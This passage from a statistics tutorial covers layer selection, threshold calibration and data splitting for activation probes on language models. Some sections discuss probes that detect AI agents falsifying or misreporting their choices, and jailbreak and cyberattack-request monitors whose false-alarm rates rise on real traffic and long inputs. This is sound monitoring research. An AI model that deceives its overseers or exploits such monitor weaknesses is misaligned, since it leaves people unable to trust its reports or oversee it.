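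The effect was much smaller in *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to read properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from 16 models. The study used 11 tasks with about 800 examples each and probed 12 layers in every model. It divided the examples into three folds by word and, for each test fold, chose the layer that was most accurate on the other two. The highest accuracy of any layer was 0.001 to 0.019 above the accuracy of the layers chosen this way, depending on the task.

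That is about what the formula predicts. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error on 800 independent examples is 0.014, and 12 equally good layers with independent errors would give an optimism of 0.023. Correlated errors and real differences between layers should make the optimism smaller. As the paper acknowledges, the rule did not completely separate layer selection from testing. The probes used to choose the layer for a fold had trained partly on that fold, so some information about the test examples could still have influenced the choice.

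Even slight optimism in the scores could have mattered here, because the paper's main claim is that one kind of spelling information grows with model size. In preliminary runs, Acharya and colleagues had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more candidate layers. A 16-layer model has about five candidates and a 40-layer model about ten, which raises m(k) from 1.16 to 1.54. Larger models are usually deeper, so this alone would have made scores rise slightly with size. Probing 12 layers in every model removed this advantage, and the remaining optimism did not increase with depth.

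In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed whether a model represents an answer as correct, after reducing the activations to a few directions that vary most with the label. They report a bias of +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large, and conclude that choosing settings did not inflate their results. However, these two figures don't measure selection optimism, because they come from comparing nested cross-validation, which chose the number of directions afresh for each test fold, with ordinary cross-validation fixed at eight directions.

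Neither side of that comparison picks the setting with the best test score, so the comparison can't measure how much doing so would raise the score. The −0.026 means that choosing the number of directions separately for each fold did better than always using eight. Scores varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between folds, so both differences could easily be noise. The check does support the narrower conclusion that eight directions was not an unusually lucky setting. It provides little evidence about the layer, because the appendix describing the procedure lists only the number of directions as searched, although the main text mentions both.

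Cho and colleagues did report the highest score when they compared their method with P(True), which asks the model how likely an answer is to be true. For each dataset, they tried eight settings for the number of directions, chose the one with the highest cross-validated AUROC, and reported that same AUROC. On SciQ, a set of science questions, three directions gave 0.967, against 0.952 for P(True). Eight directions, the number fixed elsewhere in the paper, gave 0.952, the same as P(True). But one, two, three and five directions all scored between 0.960 and 0.967, so choosing the number on an independent selection set would probably have preserved most of the lead.

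### Comparing SAE probes with simpler methods

Choosing between methods creates the same problem as choosing between layers, and Kantamneni and colleagues' study of 113 datasets shows how it can mislead careful researchers. They tested whether SAE probes help someone who already has ordinary probes. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Most experiments used layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B.

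An early version of the work was favourable to SAEs. In a forum post written after a two-week research sprint, the two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, reported tests on more than 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons across datasets and training sizes, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, SAE probes beat the baselines on more than 40% of the datasets, and when more labels were wrong, on more than 60%. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a researcher's tools.

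Win rates like these are hard to interpret without knowing how often a win would recur on new test data. A method whose true score is lower by half the standard deviation of the measured difference still wins 31% of comparisons by luck. A win rate of 27% or 35% could therefore occur even if SAE probes were slightly worse on every dataset. The rates above 50% under heavy label noise are harder to explain by luck, but Subhash and Josh had also used test results to choose the SAE that beat the baselines most often.

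For the full paper, the researchers adopted a rule they call the "quiver of arrows". Each probing method is an arrow, and the researcher may shoot only one per task. They choose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and record its AUROC on test data. They do this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added:

gain = test AUROC of the method chosen from baselines and SAE probes − test AUROC of the method chosen from baselines alone

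The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, each with ten candidate settings. If validation data favour an SAE probe that does worse on the test set, the gain is negative. Taking the higher of the two test scores would remove that possibility. With *S* and *B* for the test scores of the SAE probe and the baseline, the apparent gain would be

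max(S, B) − B = max(0, S − B)

The apparent gain would include every case where the SAE won by luck but none where it lost. Suppose both methods have a true AUROC of 0.80 and their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The apparent gain would then average about 0.013 with 100 test examples, the smallest test set in the study, and 0.003 with 1,945, the study's average. Averaging over 113 datasets would make these figures more precise but not bring them closer to zero.

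With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the quiver rule selected an SAE probe on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test AUROC. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce or one class was rare. They tried 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 and 19 class ratios from 5% to 95% positive, but found no meaningful gain in either case. SAE probes also did not improve results overall on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, although they did better on a few datasets.

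In a post accompanying the paper, Subhash and Josh say they had been excited about SAE wins on some very noisy datasets. When they chose the method by validation AUROC instead of taking the maximum over test AUROCs, they could not reliably tell which method would do better, and they concluded that they had probably been right by chance. They do not say whether these were the wins reported in the first post.

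Their result doesn't prove that the wins were luck. SAE probes might be better on some of those datasets, with validation sets too small or noisy to show which ones. Testing the same frozen probes on a second batch of examples would distinguish the two explanations, since lucky wins would not recur. Either way, someone choosing a method with the data at hand can't use an advantage that they can't identify in advance.

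A second apparent success shrank for a different reason. On 60 of the datasets, the researchers let SAE probes use every token of the text by taking each latent's highest value. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. The researchers then added a baseline that learned how much weight to give each token, and they used validation data to choose between the versions of each method. The share fell to 8.7%. Separate test data can't correct for researchers developing one side of a comparison further than the other.

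The paper still contains some selection on test data. To narrow down the many available SAEs, the researchers computed each one's average test AUROC across all datasets and kept the SAEs with the most latents active at once, in three dictionary sizes. They acknowledge that this is a slight leak.

Choosing SAEs that did well on the test data can't explain the negative result, because it would raise the SAE probes' scores, and they still lost. The leak's effect is also likely to be small. Even if every dataset had only 100 test examples, an average AUROC of 0.80 over 113 datasets would have a standard error of about 0.004, so picking SAEs with lucky scores could raise the average only slightly. The same leak would matter more in a paper that reported a small SAE advantage.

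The choice of layer is a better reason for doubt. The researchers used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and they chose the layer for Llama the same way. If SAE probes work better at some other layer, the researchers would have missed it. This limits the conclusion to layers that suit ordinary probes, though it isn't leakage.

The quiver rule could also be unfair to SAEs, because each extra SAE probe adds another chance of choosing a candidate on validation data that does worse on the test set. Kantamneni and colleagues concede this, so they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the baseline, without the rule. The SAE probe still did worse on average in every condition they tested.

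### Selection sets that mislead

A separate selection set keeps the test score unbiased, but it leads to a good choice only if the candidates rank roughly the same on it as they would on future data. Kantamneni and colleagues abandoned their selection rule in two conditions because they expected the rankings not to match.

In one of them, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random, and the validation labels came from the same corrupted pool. If the classes are equally common and a fraction *f* of the labels is flipped, a probe with true AUROC *A* has an expected AUROC on the corrupted labels of

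0.5 + (1 − 2f)(A − 0.5)

With 30% of labels flipped, two probes with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 have expected scores of 0.66 and 0.64. The better probe still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02. For 1,024 examples, the study's usual procedure sets aside about 205 for validation, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.04. With half the labels flipped, every candidate has an expected score of 0.5, so the choice is arbitrary. The researchers therefore fixed one SAE probe in advance and compared it with logistic regression using clean test labels. The SAE probe did no better. Correcting only the selection set's labels would also have made the selection rule usable again.

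A selection set can also be too easy or too small to separate the candidates. When Kantamneni and colleagues had only a handful of training examples, many methods reached a perfect validation AUROC. They broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so they mostly selected SAE probes at the smallest training sizes. A reader who counted how often they selected each method could mistake this for evidence that SAEs work well with little data.

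Ties between layers can do more damage. Suppose the false statements in the running example's selection set are so crude that every layer from the fifth onwards separates them perfectly from the true ones. Many programs return the first of several tied layers, so the researchers would choose layer 5. That layer may respond only to odd combinations of words and be near chance on plausible falsehoods, which a later layer could have detected. The researchers would get a correct but disappointing test score and might conclude that the model doesn't represent truth. Plotting the selection scores for all layers would reveal the tie, and harder selection examples would break it.

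When positives are rare, scores on a selection set are much noisier than its total size suggests. Suppose researchers are choosing a probe to flag unsafe replies, using a selection set of 98 safe replies and two unsafe ones. At a true AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.19, six times what it would be with 100 examples of each class. Even an unlimited number of safe replies would leave it at about 0.19, because the score would still depend on where the two unsafe replies happen to fall in the ranking. The researchers would do better to fix the layer in advance, or to choose it on a related dataset with more positives.

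Near-ties in validation score can make a result unstable even when the procedure is clean. Jeon and colleagues twice measured how much pretraining improved the probe for one model, LUNA, on APAVA. They chose the stage on validation data both times, but the improvement was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other. Several stages had almost the same validation score, and small changes between the runs determined which one was chosen. Reporting only one run would have made the result look more precise than it was.

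Kantamneni and colleagues also dropped their rule when the training and test data came from different sources. For eight tasks, they built test sets that differed from the training data, for instance by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. In one task, detecting whether a text contains the phrase "living room", they trained on English and tested on French. A single latent whose description mentioned living rooms had a validation AUROC of 1.0 in English but only 0.64 in French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all.

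The other latents show that English scores were a poor guide to the French ranking. Among the eight latents with the largest differences between classes, the one with the second-highest English score (0.92) had the lowest French score (0.45). A latent described as responding to laboratory materials ranked only sixth in English (0.73) but first in French (0.65). The researchers didn't find out why, but suggest that the description may be wrong or that the French test set has some quirk. More English validation data would have measured the English ranking more precisely, but wouldn't have made it a better guide to the French one.

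### Choosing with labels from the target setting

When the source changes, researchers are tempted to choose the layer using labelled examples from the test setting. The score then applies only to people who have such labels, as with the choice of principal components in the study by Yoo and Skapars. If the same examples also serve as the test set, the score is too high even for those people.

The examples used to choose the layer also affect how large the drop between two settings appears. Suppose the researchers train their 32 truth probes on statements about people and also test them on statements about chemistry. Layer 12 has the highest AUROC on people, with 0.95 there and 0.70 on chemistry. Layer 20 has the highest on chemistry, with 0.80 there and 0.93 on people. Choosing the best layer for people gives a drop of 0.25, while choosing the best layer for chemistry gives 0.13. Using the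 best layer for each subject gives 0.15, but the two scores then come from different probes. A reported drop therefore means little unless the paper states which examples were used to choose the layer and whether both scores come from the same probe.

Choosing several probes on one benchmark causes a milder form of selection optimism. Suppose researchers train 480 probes, each with a true AUROC of 0.80, and keep the six that do best on a benchmark of 100 positives and 100 negatives. If the correlation between the probes' errors is 0.75, the six probes' average AUROC on that benchmark would be about 0.04 too high. Their average on benchmarks not used for selection would not have this bias. Reporting the selection benchmark separately keeps readers from mistaking its inflated results for unbiased ones.

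Sometimes researchers can use what they know about the target without using labels from it. For three of the shifted tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank the eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, given the expected change in the data. Using only the top-ranked latent instead of all eight raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of the tasks, but didn't help in the third. The improvements were small compared with the losses caused by the shift, but someone with no labelled French text could also choose latents this way.

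Repeatedly using a benchmark during development can have the same effect as selecting on it directly. Jeon and colleagues kept or dropped architectural changes to their model according to how well probes did on Lee2019, then used Lee2019 to compare the model with public ones. Their model ranked first, with an AUROC of 0.709 against 0.570 for the runner-up. They mark these results as affected by "developer contact", because choosing the layer on separate data doesn't remove the benchmark's influence on the model itself.

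Other results suggest that this contact doesn't explain the whole lead. The model also came first, by 0.795 to 0.768, on a task the researchers added later, detecting the brain's response to a rare stimulus. And it came last of the six models on APAVA, even though the researchers had saved versions throughout pretraining and kept the one for which pretraining improved the APAVA probe most.

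## Setting the decision threshold

Once the researchers have chosen a layer and a method, they have a score for every statement, but they need a threshold to turn the scores into verdicts. The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, but accuracy and F1 depend on the threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and the detection rate (the share of positives that the probe flags). The detection rate at a fixed FPR also requires a threshold, and the examples used to set that threshold must be separate from both the training and test sets.

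### Results that depend on the threshold

A probe with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate when the threshold allows few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsification by AI agents. With the threshold set for an FPR of 2% on neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the positive trajectories, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, the same AUROC would give detection rates of about 79% and 71%, so some neutral turns probably score unusually high.

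Small changes in the threshold can matter even more. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals to identify jailbreak prompts. On one family of prompts, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942, and its detection rate rose from 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4% to 100% at an FPR of 7.6%. When results are this sensitive, adjusting the threshold after seeing them can greatly change the reported detection rate.

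Tuning the threshold on test labels raises measured accuracy even for a probe that has learned nothing. On 80 true and 80 false statements, such a probe has an expected accuracy of 50% at any threshold fixed in advance. If the researchers try every threshold and report the best accuracy, they will get 54.6% on average, and 58.7% with only 20 statements of each kind. F1 is even more misleading, because flagging every statement in a balanced test set already gives 0.67. In *Phantom Merge* (2026), a study of agents that misreport their choices, a word-frequency classifier flagged all 274 test claims at a common threshold of 0.05, so its detection rate of 1.000 was meaningless.

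Setting the threshold on test negatives alone does less harm, and some comparisons call for it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares activation-based monitors with language models' own refusals. A monitor can catch more harmful prompts than the model refuses just by flagging more prompts of every kind, so the researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many benign test prompts as the model had refused. At the best position for reading activations, monitoring caught 44% of harmful prompts and refusal caught 32%. This compares rankings fairly, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have found that threshold without the test prompts.

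*CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated text about disasters, sets thresholds for FPRs of 5% and 1% on a calibration corpus. It reports the resulting test rates separately from results that describe the ranking.

The rates also have to come from counting actual decisions. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a mistake in public code that estimated the FPR at a threshold of 0.5 by interpolating between other thresholds. For one classifier the code gave an FPR of 50.0%, but the classifier had flagged only 23 of 1,500 negatives, or 1.5%. Counting directly changed the FPR in 19 of 21 configurations, and nobody could have found the error from the AUROC.

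### Why training scores set the threshold too low

The researchers already have scores for hundreds of false statements in the training set, so they might set the threshold there. The earlier formula for logistic regression shows why those scores are too low. The score of a training negative *j* includes a contribution from its own activation:

−(1/λ) · pⱼ · |aⱼ|²

This term is always negative, and it is absent for new false statements. It is largest in magnitude for negatives that the probe still gives a high probability of being positive, and these negatives determine the threshold for a low FPR.

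For a probe that uses the difference between class means, the size of the effect has a simple approximation. Suppose the activations have *p* independent coordinates with variance 1, there are *n* training examples per class, and the true class means are a distance Δ apart. Training negatives then score lower than new ones by about this many standard deviations:

(p/n) / √(Δ² + 2p/n)

With 4,096 coordinates, 360 examples per class and Δ = 3, the shift is 2.0 standard deviations. A threshold that only 5% of training negatives exceed would flag about 65% of new negatives, even though the probe's AUROC on new statements would still be 0.87. With 50 coordinates, the FPR would be 5.5%. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so a real probe's FPR should lie between these two values.

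Two detectors that aren't probes show large errors of this type. Both measure distance from a set of reference examples, and this distance is too small for the reference examples themselves. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) tried to flag text collections that contain machine-written material. When they took the threshold from the scores of the examples used to fit the reference, the FPR was about four times the 5% target. The reference sample had only 15 examples, but its small size can explain only part of the excess. The 95th percentile of 15 scores from fresh examples lies between the two highest, so new negatives would exceed it 6% to 13% of the time on average. Setting the threshold on a separate pool and using a more stable estimate of the covariances brought the FPR close to the target.

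*SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a cough detector that rejects sounds too far from a reference set of correctly detected coughs. Both the reference set and the threshold came from the validation set. F1 was 82.0% on the validation set and 34.3% on the test set, because the threshold rejected many real coughs. The paper groups this with cases where settings failed to transfer between datasets, but using the validation set for both purposes may be enough to explain the drop. A third split of the same recordings would have tested this explanation.

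Thresholds set on training scores can also work well. *FEND* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic voices on phone calls, set thresholds on human clips from the training half and applied them unchanged to clips from other calls. At targets of 1%, 2% and 5%, the test FPR was always within one percentage point of the target. That would be expected of a detector with few fitted weights and several hundred training negatives. At the 1% target, however, an FPR within one point could still be almost twice the intended rate.

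### A threshold from fresh negatives

Fresh negatives avoid this bias, and a simple rule turns their scores into a threshold. Take *n* negatives that played no part in building the probe, and let *a* be the target FPR. Sort their scores from lowest to highest and use the *k*-th as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. If *k* is greater than *n*, there are too few negatives for the target, and the rule sets the threshold at infinity, so the probe flags nothing.

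*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. If all orderings of a future negative's score and the *n* calibration scores are equally likely, the future score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k, so the probability of a false alarm is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most *a*. Ties can only lower this probability.

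In the running example, the calibration set has 80 false statements and the target FPR is 5%. Under the rule, the threshold is the 77th-lowest score, which gives an average FPR of 4/81, or 4.9%. Using the 76th would put exactly 4 of the 80 scores (5%) above the threshold, but the average FPR would be 5/81, or 6.2%.

At a target of 1%, the running example has no finite threshold. With 98 negatives, *k* is 99, which is one more than the number of scores. With 99 negatives, *k* is still 99, so the highest score becomes the threshold.

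The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set may have an actual FPR above or below the target. For continuous scores and independent examples, this FPR follows a beta distribution, with standard deviation √(a(1 − a)/(n + 2)) when (n + 1)a is a whole number. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the corresponding result for conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out scores to control error rates. For a target of 1%, the distribution gives these figures:

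| Fresh negatives | Threshold | Average FPR | Standard deviation, points | FPR exceeded by 1 in 20 calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest score | 1% | 1.0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 3rd highest | 1% | 0.6 | 2.1% |
| 999 | 10th highest | 1% | 0.3 | 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 100th highest | 1% | 0.1 | 1.2% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. With a target FPR of 1%, however, the actual FPR would still have a standard deviation of nearly a third of the target. Stricter targets need more negatives. *FARE* (2026), a method for checking which model generated an image, calculates that with 10,000 calibration scores and a target of 0.1%, the actual FPR will be between 0.048% and 0.171% in 95% of cases.

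Adding a few negatives doesn't always help, because the rule can only set the threshold at a whole-number rank. With 99 to 198 negatives, the threshold for a 1% target is the highest score, so the average FPR falls from 1% to 0.5% as negatives are added. The probe then raises fewer false alarms than the target allows and misses more positives as a result. At 199, the threshold moves to the second-highest score and the average returns to 1%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the general formula for the gap between the target and the average FPR, which is always smaller than 1/(n + 1) for n negatives.

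Someone who can't accept an even chance of exceeding the target may want a guarantee for the particular threshold in use. With 299 fresh negatives, setting the threshold at the highest score instead of the third highest keeps the FPR at or below 1% with 95% confidence, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. *ShiftGuard* (2026) provides this kind of guarantee for an image classifier that can decline to answer. It computes upper bounds on the error rate that hold simultaneously for a list of methods and thresholds fixed beforehand, so choosing the best item doesn't invalidate the bounds. If no threshold meets the target, it returns "not certified" and reports the error rate as undefined, not as zero.

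Even if the threshold is right, the size of the test set limits how precisely the false-alarm rate can be measured. *FEND* had 1,324 human clips in its test half and did not report targets below 1%, because a target of 0.5% would allow only about six false alarms, too few to compare detectors reliably.

### Negatives that come in groups

The proof requires the calibration scores and the future score to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, but scores generally aren't exchangeable when the calibration set contains several statements about one person and the future statement is about someone else.

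Suppose a test uses 1,000 false statements, 50 about each of 20 people, and the probe gives all statements about one person the same score. For a 1% target, the rule sets the threshold at the 991st-lowest score, which is the score of the highest-scoring person. A new person has a 1/21 chance of scoring above all 20, so the average FPR is 4.8%. Writing more statements about the same 20 people wouldn't lower this average. Grouping can therefore make the FPR less predictable and also raise its average above the target.

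Effects are usually milder. The running example's calibration set has two false statements about each of 40 people. If both statements about a person always had the same score, the average FPR at the 5% target would still be 4.9%, but its standard deviation would rise from 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

Drawing one negative at random from each group restores the exchangeability needed for claims about new people. With 20 people, however, this leaves only 20 scores, which are too few to give a finite threshold for a 1% target.

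The right threshold also depends on whether false alarms are counted per turn or per trajectory. *AgentDecept* counts false alarms by turn but detections by trajectory. If each harmless trajectory has ten neutral turns, and each turn has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless trajectories will have at least one. A company that reviews whole conversations should therefore calibrate on the highest score in each harmless conversation.

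### Freezing the score before the last step

Yun and colleagues divide their ordinary data into three parts because they fit their detector in two stages before setting its threshold. The detector identifies images altered to make a classifier err. One of its two scores measures how badly small networks reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. The other measures how unstable the classifier's output is when the image changes slightly.

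They trained the reconstruction networks and the image transformations on 40,000 unaltered images. They used another 5,000 to estimate how each of the two scores is distributed on ordinary inputs, because the scores are on different scales. The detector converts each score to its position in that distribution and combines the two positions. They then set the threshold on 5,000 further images and measured the false positive rate on a final 5,000.

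The score must be fixed before the third step because the proof requires it to treat calibration images and future images alike. If the calibration images had also trained the reconstruction networks, those networks would probably reconstruct them better than new images, and the threshold would be too low. Using the calibration images to choose between detectors would also make them differ from future images. *Phantom Merge* acknowledges a similar overlap for one of its scores, where the same split was used to set the threshold and to fit the weights for combining the score's components.

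At a target of 5%, the FPR on the final images was 5.58% (95% interval 4.98% to 6.25%). Yun and colleagues also repeatedly drew smaller calibration sets from one pool of 5,000 images. With 100 images per set, the FPR had a standard deviation of 2.00 percentage points, close to the 2.15 predicted by the beta distribution. With 2,500 images, it was 0.25 points, well below the predicted 0.44, probably because the larger sets overlapped heavily. Resampling one pool therefore makes large calibration sets look more precise than they are.

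### When the population changes

These precautions don't help if future negatives come from a different population. Yun and colleagues' threshold gave an FPR of 5.22% on images with changed brightness, 35.00% on images with added noise and 78.78% on pixelated images. Setting new thresholds on images with the same changes, without retraining the detector, brought all five FPRs they measured to between 4.50% and 5.36%.

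Tehabsim and colleagues found the same problem when they moved from curated prompts to real users' text. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions. They then applied those thresholds to benign prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot traffic. The table gives the results for a linear probe, with detection rates averaged over twelve families of jailbreak prompts.

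| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probe's actual false positive rate (FPR) was two to five times the target. For MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with reference prompts layer by layer, the FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% on ToxicChat. The rate can also fall. Another detector, HiddenDetect, flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts on Mistral.

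Even with only 200 calibration examples, chance would rarely produce an FPR above about 9%. MTK also had a lower FPR when its threshold came from equally small samples of ToxicChat. For MTK and the probe, part of the explanation is that 300 of their 800 benign training prompts came from Dolly. The team removed those exact prompts from the calibration set, but the remaining Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. Training negatives can therefore distort a threshold when they come from the same source as the calibration data, even if no example appears in both sets.

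The last two columns show how much of the apparent detection depended on the extra false alarms. Setting thresholds on separate ToxicChat prompts brought the FPR near 5%, but lowered the probe's average detection rate by 20 to 36 percentage points. At a 1% FPR target, the average detection rate was between 19% and 42%, although the average AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.95.

A single threshold can also fail on only some of the traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds on validation data that deliberately differed from the test data. One linear probe, which uses the highest value of a moving average over the tokens, had an FPR of 1.01% on short benign prompts, 13.55% on very long ones, and 75.41% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security. In a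 longer text, the moving average has more chances to cross the threshold. A probe that averaged over all tokens flagged only 0.5% of the long benign prompts, but it missed 99.13% of the long harmful ones. If most traffic were short, an overall FPR would hide both failures, so researchers should report rates for each kind of input.

The obvious remedy is to calibrate on real traffic, which companies have plenty of. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares probes and other classifiers after setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat exchanges. By the order-statistic rule, such a target requires at least 999 negatives. But real traffic seldom comes with reliable labels, and some of it is harmful. If 0.5% of exchanges are harmful and all of them score near the top, a threshold that flags 1% of the traffic has an FPR of only about 0.5%. The probe then raises fewer false alarms than intended,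 but it misses harmful exchanges that a correct threshold would have caught. Checking the labels of the highest-scoring calibration examples corrects most of this error, because the other examples have little influence on the threshold.

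## Dividing limited data among the jobs, in one study and in public benchmarks

A company can take thousands of calibration examples from its own traffic, but the researchers in the running example have only 300 people. Each person they use to set the threshold leaves one fewer for training or testing. Their original plan needed fewer people because it used the same 180 for the basis and for training. Giving each of the five jobs its own people makes it easier to see how many each job uses.

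### A complete protocol for 300 people

The researchers divide the people, not the statements, so all four statements about a person do the same job.

| Job | People | Statements | What this amount of data provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | 50 | 200 | Each coordinate's mean, with a standard error of 7% of its standard deviation |
| Training | 100 | 400 | 200 examples of each class |
| Selection | 40 | 160 | A standard error of 0.035 for each layer's AUROC |
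| Calibration | 50 | 200 | 100 false statements, barely enough for a 1% FPR target |
| Test | 60 | 240 | A standard error of 0.029 for the final AUROC |

These figures treat the statements as independent and assume a true AUROC of 0.80. The researchers then follow these steps:

1. Assign every person to a job and save the list.
2. Run all 1,200 statements through the language model and store the last token's activation at each of the 32 layers.
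3. Compute each coordinate's mean and standard deviation from the basis statements, and use them to rescale all the activations.
4. Train one probe per layer on the training statements, with a penalty chosen in advance.
5. Compute each probe's AUROC on the selection statements and keep the layer with the highest.
6. Score the false calibration statements with that probe and set the threshold by the order-statistic rule.
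7. Freeze the procedure, score the test statements once, and report the AUROC, the detection rate and the FPR.

The standard error in the last row of the table comes from a common approximation for an AUROC of *A* measured on *n* positives and *n* negatives:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the probability that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the probability that one positive outscores two negatives. With A = 0.80 and n = 120, the standard error is 0.029, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.86. If the two true statements about a person always had the same score, and so did the two false ones, the test set would be only as informative as 60 examples of each class, and the standard error would be 0.041. Resampling whole people instead of single statements gives an interval that accounts for this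 correlation.

Clustering also affects the threshold. For a 1% target, the threshold is the highest of the 100 calibration scores. If the false statements are independent, this gives an average FPR of 1/101, or about 1%. If both false statements about a person always had the same score, the average would be 1/51, or about 2%.

The test set is too small to check the 1% target. It has 120 false statements, so a probe with an FPR of 1% would flag about one of them. Even if the probe flagged none, the 95% upper bound on its FPR would be about 2.5%. The researchers would do better to report results at a 5% FPR, where the calibration set gives a more stable threshold and the test FPR has a standard error of about two percentage points.

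A ready-made basis, such as the raw coordinates or a published SAE, frees the 50 basis people for another job. Their value for training depends on how many directions the activations vary in. For a probe that uses the difference between class means, with *p* independent coordinates, *n* training examples per class and true class means a distance Δ apart, the distance between the classes on new statements is approximately

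d = Δ² / √(Δ² + 2p/n)

With Δ = 3 and 4,096 independent coordinates, going from 100 to 150 training people raises the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.85. With 50 coordinates, the AUROC is 0.98 either way, so the extra people are more useful in the test or calibration set. Adding them to the test set lowers the standard error of the AUROC from 0.029 to 0.021. Adding them to the calibration set lowers the standard deviation of the FPR at a 1% target from 1.0 to 0.7 percentage points.

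### Jobs that can share data

Only the test set has to be separate from all the others. If the basis, training, selection and calibration sets include some of the same people, the final score is still unbiased, but the probe or the threshold may be worse.

| Jobs that use the same people | Effect on the finished procedure |
|---|---|
| Basis and training | Usually none, but the probe may be worse if the basis overfits |
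| Training and selection | The researchers may keep a layer whose probe overfits |
| Training and calibration | The FPR exceeds its target, sometimes by a large amount |
| Selection and calibration | The FPR tends to exceed its target slightly |

Basis and training are the safest two jobs to do with the same data. In the running example, sharing would give both jobs 150 people, and a mean and standard deviation per coordinate are too simple to overfit much. But an SAE or a full whitening transform fitted to a few hundred statements can represent those statements better than new ones. A probe trained on the same statements then learns from activations that look cleaner than future ones. Fitting the basis on data from different people avoids this mismatch.

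Training and layer selection shouldn't use the same statements. Without a strong regularization penalty, every layer's probe can fit the training statements perfectly, so the layers would tie at an AUROC of 1.

When selection and calibration use the same people, the layer with the highest AUROC tends to be one where those people's false statements happened to score low, so the threshold set on them tends to be too low for new people. The effect is small if the layers make similar errors. Using all 90 people for both steps would give the researchers 180 negatives instead of 100, which might justify an FPR slightly above the target and the loss of the order-statistic rule's guarantee.

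The researchers can also reuse the selection people for training once they have chosen a layer. Retraining that layer's probe on both groups increases the training set from 100 people to 140. They have to do this before calibration, because retraining changes the scale of the scores and makes any earlier threshold invalid.

### Fixing the split and the choices in advance

A random split is reproducible only while the random seed, the software and the order of the data stay the same. If the researchers add ten people and run the script again, someone may move from the test set to the training set. Assigning people by a hash prevents this. A hash function turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. The researchers combine a fixed phrase with each person's identifier, hash the result, and divide by 30. People with remainders 0 to 4 go into the basis set,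 5 to 14 into training, 15 to 18 into selection, 19 to 23 into calibration and 24 to 29 into test.

These ranges give the same proportions as the table, but only on average. Among 300 people, the number in the test set has a standard deviation of about seven. Adding people doesn't change anyone else's assignment, and colleagues who use the same rule get the same split. The researchers have to hash the group's identifier, not the statement's, and each group must have only one identifier, because "Marie Curie" and "Maria Skłodowska-Curie" would have different hashes and could land in different sets. The researchers also have to choose the fixed phrase only once, because trying several and keeping the split with the best test result would be another form of selection on test data.

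Before opening the test set, the researchers should save the basis, the weights, the layer, the threshold and the code that computes the results. They should also write down their main measure and how they will treat statements that cause an error or have a disputed label. If they leave these choices until they have seen the results, they can pick the options that make the results look best.

If the test reveals a bug, the researchers should fix it and report the results from before and after the fix. If the test gives them an idea for a better probe, they need new people to test it on, because they have used the old test set to choose the design. Baygin and colleagues classify any subset used for early stopping or for choosing settings as development data, and reserve the word "test" for data not used in development.

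### Nested grouped cross-validation

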